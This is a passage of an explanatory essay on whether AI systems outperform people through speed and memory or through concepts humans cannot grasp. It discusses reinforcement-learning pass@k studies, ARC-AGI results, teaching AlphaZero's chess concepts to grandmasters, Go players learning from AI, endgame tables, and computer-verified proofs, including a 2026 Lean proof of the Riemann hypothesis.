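Experiments on time come closer to separating the effects of speed from those of quality, because the network can stay the same. Most of them concern reinforcement learning, the main method companies use to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the network to make text like the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new ways of reasoning or only makes it quicker to find ones it could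 already produce. If it only makes the model quicker, the "base model" (the model before this training) should do equally well if given more attempts.

Researchers compare the two using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. With one attempt it will probably fail, but with 128 attempts it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance on each attempt is practically zero, 128 attempts won't help.

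The measure is informative only for a realistic number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write out every proof, as would a machine that typed at random. Succeeding "in principle" in this way is therefore not evidence of understanding.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised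 the one-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

A base model might reach some correct answers by luck, especially if the answer is a single number. Yue and colleagues therefore read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning throughout. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

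*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. A small model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but even before training it could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly improved how the model set out its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

In these cases, reinforcement learning worked much like a speed-up, letting the model do in one attempt what had previously taken dozens. But the base model could match the trained model only because a program picked out the correct attempt. Pass@k gives full credit for one right answer among 127 wrong ones, even if the model can't tell which is right. A person who produced answers this way would not seem to understand the subject.

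Yue's team found that another method, distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts the team tested.

### Evidence that training adds new abilities

In ProRL, a 2025 project, researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using unusually long reinforcement learning. They argued that base models catch up with trained ones only in subjects where the base models are already strong, and that training can greatly expand a model's reasoning in other subjects. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, later tested ProRL's models with up to thousands of attempts per question.

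Their results partly support both sides. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the ProRL model got 96 per cent right with one attempt and the base model got 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of task, the ProRL model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed. Overall, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model may find or miss a very rare solution, but the ProRL model still lost access to more solutions than it gained.

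Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test, because the researchers know exactly what a model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual operations but no combinations of them. The models learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model that learned to solve problems its base version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

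Models did less well in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two strategies learned through reinforcement learning to choose the better one for each problem. Models that had seen only one strategy improved on longer problems but then stalled at 50 to 60 per cent, because they had no other strategy to choose.

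In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) thinks the results conflict because the base models started from different points. Her experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Three small models received different lessons and then the same reinforcement learning, on problems that combined two to four operations. The table gives their one-attempt scores before and after the reinforcement learning.

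| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 worked combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 worked combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models in the second row could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but never solved a combined test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before the training began, which gave the training some successes to reinforce. Qu found this in Gemma's training records.

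Reinforcement learning depends on such successes because it works by comparing attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. More practice of this kind can turn a very rare success into a reliable skill, but it needs some success to start from. Vinge's dog would have the same problem if it never succeeded once in its thousand years.

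A little teaching can give a model its first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score for 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed on 538 test problems, and after the training they could solve 226 of these. They could no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

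These gains resemble those of the chimpanzees that learned to use tokens. The model's size stayed the same, and a few examples from a more capable teacher let it solve problems it had failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. It might have solved some of them with thousands of attempts, so the experiment shows a limit in practice rather than in principle.

### The rise in ARC-AGI scores

Most of these experiments used small models. The strongest models have improved far more, and one of the clearest records of this comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

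François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the test run by the organisation ARC Prize. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces ARC Prize's results, lists the best scores from December 2025, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists those from early 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
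|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| Early 2026 | Confluence Lab's system, built around existing models | 97.9% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The first and last rows show different models, o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed its training methods between them, so the higher score doesn't show that more speed and memory produced a new kind of ability. The systems from Poetiq and Confluence Lab also rely on software, written by their engineers, that directs a model's work. Poetiq's system cost about $30 per puzzle, against $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, so it used more computation as well as better instructions. To credit the rise to speed and memory alone, someone would have to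 run o3 itself with far more of both and get a similar score.

### One model with more reasoning and more memory

ARC Prize came closer to that kind of comparison with a later test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons before each move. It also compares two memory setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's own setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long.

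| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only notes, more reasoning raised its score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, although a little reasoning was worse than none. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest effort, well above its best score with notes alone.

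The network was the same in every run, so the results are good evidence that more time and memory can greatly increase what a mind achieves. The two setups also differed much as paper and working memory do, since written notes didn't fully replace the reasoning behind them. But the model may have left useful things out of its notes. The scores don't show that extra memory let the model form a concept it couldn't have formed otherwise.

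### What a high score shows about understanding

ARC-AGI tests understanding in a reasonable way, by putting a model in unfamiliar situations. When its earlier reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of the game levels. A system trying moves blindly would have needed many more. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects and the moves it planned, and wrote down the games' rules in logical form. This suggests that it had worked out how the games behaved and could use that knowledge to plan.

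The comparison with people has limits. ARC Prize's human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles and had no scratch pad. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that mastering the games doesn't prove a system has general intelligence, because the real world is more complex and open-ended.

A good score on one type of question can also hide failure on a simpler one. Some of Qu's models never studied the operation G by itself but saw it in 300 worked combinations. After reinforcement learning, they solved 17 to 40 per cent of the combined problems. Before it, they already used G correctly in some complete solutions, but they almost always failed when she asked them to apply G alone, which a person who understood the operation would find easiest.

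Searle would say that no test score could show that a model understands, because the man in his Chinese room gives correct answers without understanding Chinese. Someone who accepts performance on new cases as evidence can still ask how widely a model can apply what it has learned, and whether it can explain why a rule holds.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI couldn't show that a machine has concepts people can't form, because people can solve all its puzzles and games.

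## Experiments in teaching people what game-playing AI has learned

The best chess and Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. If their advantage comes only from speed, memory and experience, people should be able to learn what the programs have discovered, given a good teacher and enough time. Teaching should fail if the programs rely on concepts that people can't form.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good program to test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in the activity of its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They first reported this experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and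 the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives each player's scores.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one layer the team studied. The team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, defined by one weight for each number. To measure how strongly a position involves the concept, they multiplied each number by its weight and added the results.

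They found these directions by studying AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, the program explores many continuations and picks the one that looks best. The team compared the positions in this line of play with those in lines that AlphaZero had rated as worse. They then calculated the simplest direction on which the chosen line consistently scored higher, or lower for plans that avoid something.

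Suppose a network produced only three numbers, which were 2, 5, 1 in the chosen line and 2, 1, 3 in a rejected one. A direction with all its weight on the second number separates the lines, with scores of 5 and 1. A direction with a negative weight on the third number also separates them. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected lines rules out many directions that fit only by accident.

This method doesn't name or describe a concept, but the team could find other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's choice from worse ones. They turned each position into a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

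### Choosing concepts that were teachable and new

Many of the directions were useless because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, the team focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

They first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and then tried others it hadn't seen. Students that trained on a concept's puzzles learned much faster than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training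 by self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The team ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through its network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games in 7,857. The team kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 in every 1,000 that passed both filters.

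A concept can pass the novelty test even if some people already know it. The test compares what appears in games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

### Two of AlphaZero's ideas

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on the square h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to White's back row (Qc1), then moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond. Yet in AlphaZero's evaluation, no other plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

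In another puzzle, the reason for AlphaZero's move is easier to state. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White is better after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

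A club player could follow that explanation, although a world-class player had missed the idea. Chess players already know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, and only the combination was new. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

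Schut and colleagues admit, though, that it isn't obvious what unites the puzzles for this concept. In another puzzle, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn close to its own king, which grandmasters would normally avoid. The player who studied the concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. The player may have grasped what the puzzles had in common, or may just have become more suspicious of natural moves.

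### How the grandmasters did

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, and no two players had the same concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or explained the solutions in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
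|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That figure looks too small, because the published scores imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one result. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

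The experiment also had no control group. The team divided the puzzles at random, so the later ones may have been easier by chance. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they look for hidden ideas anyway. A better experiment could add a second group of grandmasters who study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the AI students did.

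Because the team chose concepts that an AI student could learn from examples, the study can show that people can learn some machine knowledge, but not that they can learn all of it. It also does not show that people are unable to learn the discarded concepts, because many may have been noise and the others were never taught to people.

The five concepts on which the players didn't improve are also weak evidence of a human limit, because the players had only four worked examples of each, limited time, and no way to see what would happen if they played a different move. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero with no time limit. Deutsch would find repeated failure under those conditions much harder to explain.

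Other programs may rely less on human concepts than AlphaZero does. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may, as they put it, drift towards "alien representations", or they may just drop information that the network no longer needs so close to its final choice of move. People may still be able to learn a concept that looks alien inside a network.

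### What Go professionals learned from AI

The AlphaZero study tested four people for a short time, but Go provides a much larger record of what experts learn from machines over several years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other very strong programs followed over the next year. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

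In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move KataGo preferred. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52 per cent, the professional's move scores 97 out of 100.

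They measured novelty by how early each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the record. The score is 60 minus the number of the move where this happens, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. As the record grows, early original moves become harder to find, so novelty scores should tend to fall.

The quality of professional play changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Professionals also began playing new moves earlier in the game, despite the growing record of past games, and those moves improved. Before the programs arrived, a game's first new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points.

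Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left the record, so players could hardly have memorised a reply to the whole board. Moves 21 to 50 improved anyway.
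- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies also improved.
- They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These came earlier in games too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, as if they had happened before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so the professionals' new sequences weren't mostly copies of sequences like these.

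The tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. Go players memorise patterns for a single corner, and these remain useful when the rest of the board is new. A player could also copy a program's second choice, which would count as different from KataGo's move. Because an AI program scored the moves, those in the style of AI may have scored slightly too high.

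Players who do better on new boards have learned something more general than a list of moves. It might be a principle they could state, or a feeling for good shapes that they couldn't put into words. Only the principle clearly meets the standard of grasping why a move is good, and researchers can't tell from move records which of the two a player has learned. To find out, they could ask professionals to explain their new moves, then change one relevant feature of the board and see whether the professionals choose a different move.

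Professionals had studied Go full-time for decades without improving much by KataGo's standard, and then improved within a few years of having strong programs to learn from. This fits Halford's suggestion that a limited mind may be unable to discover a method it could still learn. But other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed, and these can't be ruled out because the study had no group of players without access to AI.

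### Perfect chess with no concepts

AlphaZero and the Go programs choose moves partly by general patterns, while chess endgame tables rely purely on storage. For every position with few pieces, a table records whether the position wins, draws or loses with perfect play, and how far away the result is. A program that looks up positions in the table never makes a mistake.

Programmers build a table by working backwards from checkmate. The computer lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those in which Black is checkmated. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to a marked position, and repeats these two steps. When it can mark no more wins for either side, the remaining positions are draws. A second program can verify the table by checking that each entry agrees with the entries for the positions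 one move later.

The chess endgame table for king and queen against king covers only about 40,000 positions. The tables for seven pieces, complete since 2018, cover about 424 trillion. In one of those positions, White needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

Endgame tables are a real version of Block's imaginary lookup table, for a much smaller task than conversation. They produce perfect answers without any concept of an attack or a weakness, so they outperform grandmasters without understanding anything that grandmasters don't.

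In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller published a position with six pieces in which White needs 262 moves to force checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's long wins and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

Anyone can memorize where six pieces stand. The difficulty is that the kings and knights move around for dozens of moves with no visible progress, and the reason for choosing one square over another may depend on a huge number of possible continuations.

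### Endgames that people did learn

Shorter endgames were once mysterious too. Players had known since the eighteenth century that a queen usually beats a rook, and they thought the win was fairly easy. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against a computer that defended with a table. He could have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves, but after 45 he realised he would not manage it within the 50 the rules allowed. He studied the endgame, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

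The grandmaster John Nunn later used the tables to write a guide for human players. The guide divides the win into stages in which the attacker breaks down one defensive arrangement after another. At the hardest stage, the attacker has to withdraw the queen from a square where it seems to dominate the board. This leaves the rook with no safe square on the row it is defending, so the defender has to move the king and give up the arrangement. Nunn thinks players need to know this method in advance because they are unlikely to find it during a game.

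This is a real explanation, but people had to find the pattern themselves in a table that contained no explanations. Their method isn't always the quickest, since players often prefer a slightly longer win that follows a plan. Someone can therefore understand how to win without understanding why a particular move in the table wins two moves sooner.

ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how the young Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, worked out how to win an endgame while lying in bed in the dark. At breakfast he announced that he had found the strategy, and he then played it flawlessly against the computer. This is only an anecdote, but in it Leko found a usable idea without a board or notes.

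### Do all correct answers have a short explanation?

The 262 moves may have no meaning that anyone could translate, although Krabbé's comparison with Estonian assumes that they do. Every winning move can be explained in one sense, by saying that all other moves win more slowly or not at all. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand this. But checking that it is true of a particular move requires going through the continuations, and the explanation doesn't help with the next position.

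A more useful explanation would be much shorter than the calculation and apply to many positions, but such an explanation may not exist. There are far fewer short rules than possible tables of answers, so most possible tables can't be produced by a short rule. Long computer proofs raise the same doubt in mathematics.

A few pages of instructions can generate endgame tables, given enough computing time, so the tables aren't random. One compressed version of the seven-piece tables is about 18.4 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The format saves space partly by leaving out entries that a program can work out, but it could not be this compact if the results had no pattern.

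Neither of these facts shows that the longest wins have an explanation people could use. The instructions for generating a table are short, but following them means doing the whole calculation, and someone who did this by hand would gain no more insight than the woman who simulated a superintelligence on paper. Much of the compression may come from dull regularities, such as a side with an extra queen nearly always winning, and the eighteen terabytes that remain are far more than anyone could learn.

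If the 549-move win has no explanation shorter than its calculation, a faster mind would only finish the calculation sooner. A mind like Locke's angel might hold all the continuations in view at once and see that the win is forced. That would be a different experience from checking them one by one, but it's unclear whether it would reveal a deeper reason for the win or just be the same calculation done instantly. Chess programs that don't use the tables can't find the longest wins during a game either, so the failure to understand them isn't unique to humans.

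There may also be patterns that nobody has found. Few players have a reason to look for them, because a game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and many of the long wins exceed this limit. Researchers could search for these patterns by training a network far smaller than the tables to play these endgames. If the network won without looking up positions or calculating far ahead, it must have learned some rule shorter than the tables. Researchers could then extract that rule, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts, and test whether grandmasters could learn it.

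## Mathematical proofs that were verified before anyone understood them

Chess players can look up perfect moves that nobody can explain, and mathematicians have had a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. It is easy to understand, but no person could have worked through the whole proof by hand.

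### The four-colour theorem

The plan of the four-colour proof is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. If a country on that map had only three neighbours, a mathematician could shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Four colours would then be enough, so the map can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. Their computer then spent more than 1,000 hours showing that such a map can't contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

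Anyone who follows this understands how the checks prove the theorem, but explaining why all the checks succeeded is much harder, because the computer had to deal with each arrangement separately.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one through and see that each step was right. With the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had to trust a computer's output, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on experiment.

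In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer used to prove the four-color theorem to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon first proves his theorems in the ordinary way, but later he starts writing that a proof is too long to include and that he has checked it. The other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they trust Simon enough to accept all his results, with "Simon says" as the justification. They end up knowing many theorems that they don't understand, and people might be in the same position with an honest superintelligence.

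Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. A proof that is easy to survey can still be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

In the 1990s a team of four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof-checking program had verified in full. That left very little reason to doubt the theorem, which mostly resolved Tymoczko's worry about trust. But both versions still needed a computer to go through hundreds of cases, and neither gave an explanation that a person could take in.

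In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers. Their program ruled them out in large groups, using 800 processors for two days, and produced a proof that took up 200 terabytes. The proof doesn't explain what is special about 7,825. There may be nothing special about it, in which case a superintelligence would have no deeper explanation either.

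### How a small memory shapes mathematics

Short statements can have very long proofs whether or not computers are involved. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2022) connects this with the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. The argument runs roughly like this. Suppose a formula could give, for any provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether a statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. But no procedure can decide this for all statements, so no such formula exists. Therefore, even the shortest proofs of some short theorems must be enormously long, and a superintelligence that started from the same axioms couldn't shorten them.

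Proofs written by people have become longer too. In 1963 mathematicians thought a 255-page proof about groups was very long. The classification of the finite simple groups, completed in 2004, fills between 10,000 and 20,000 pages across many papers.

Ruelle, a mathematical physicist, thinks the brain's limits explain why people organise mathematics as they do. The brain is slow and makes mistakes, and he estimates that its working memory holds only about seven objects. It therefore favours short formulations, so over the centuries mathematicians have chunked ideas by naming structures that the axioms never mention. For example, "group" stands for any collection of operations that people can combine and undo according to a few rules, and a student who knows the word can think about the whole collection as one thing.

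If Ruelle is right, a mind with a much larger working memory might need such concepts less, and its mathematics might look very different from ours. He suspects that the theorems people can properly understand give "a rather limited view of the whole of mathematics". This is plausible, but he gives no example of an important structure that people can't grasp.

He is also less clear about what understanding a proof involves. He describes it as checking that small pieces of the text follow from earlier pieces, and grants that a computer could do much the same. But he says that someone who checks a long computer proof step by step still doesn't have "global human understanding" of it. This fits Fortnow's experience better, since Fortnow checked every step of Håstad's proof without seeing the idea behind it.

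### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In the same essay, Ruelle wrote that creating an interesting theorem was basically beyond computers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A known formula estimates how many primes are below any given number. For a trillion, the estimate is 38,263 too high, out of about 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose "zeros", the inputs that make it equal zero, determine the size of the error. He proposed that all the zeros, apart from some easily described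 exceptions, lie on a single line.

Alpöge published a four-page note and a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the proof filled 175,187 files and contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Reading all 17 million lines at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

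Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compiled, that the proof was of that exact statement, and that several checkers written by different people accepted it. This required people to read the definitions in the statement, but not the 17 million lines of the proof.

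Maier wrote at the time that nobody, not even Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler problem, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he hasn't mastered large areas of the mathematics involved. He also held back a version in ordinary prose, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge said he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

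### The proof gets shorter

Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had written in Lean.

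Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite about 76,000 lines long, less than half a per cent of the original length. An ordinary computer could check it in an hour or two. The repository, Sernau's *grh-lean*, also held a longer edition for human readers, with about 300,000 lines of code and a guide to them. According to the repository's notes, no mathematician had yet read the proof through.

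Others wrote accounts in ordinary mathematical language, usually by directing AI models to draft them. The table compares the main versions, using figures from Jay, from McBurnett and from Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | about 17 million lines | Nothing |
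| Michael Rubinstein's working guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses on which the rest depends |
| Compact Lean proof, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Lean proof for human readers, 25 November | about 300,000 lines, plus notes | Nothing |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | Some steps, which it identifies |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof, by 30 November | 45 pages | It is only an outline |

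As of early December, the only complete published versions of the proof were computer code, because every prose version had gaps. A mathematician could learn the plan of the proof from the prose and look up any missing step in the code.

It's hard to guess how long such a proof would be. Computer scientists call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's the "de Bruijn factor", a term mentioned in Computational Complexity in September. Jay applied the ratio from Alpöge's original proof and estimated that 76,000 lines would come to under 1,300 pages, but that calculation used the joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310 pages, which is probably too low because the compact version has more mathematics in each line.

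### What people can already explain

Bartosz Naskręcki published an interactive map of the argument, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides it into 14 components and links each to the Lean code. The map also comes with a summary of the proof in three stages:

1. The arithmetic stage sets a ceiling on certain weighted sums over the primes. The ceiling is only slightly higher than the square root of x, and it holds throughout some very long stretches of numbers, which occur as far out as anyone cares to look.
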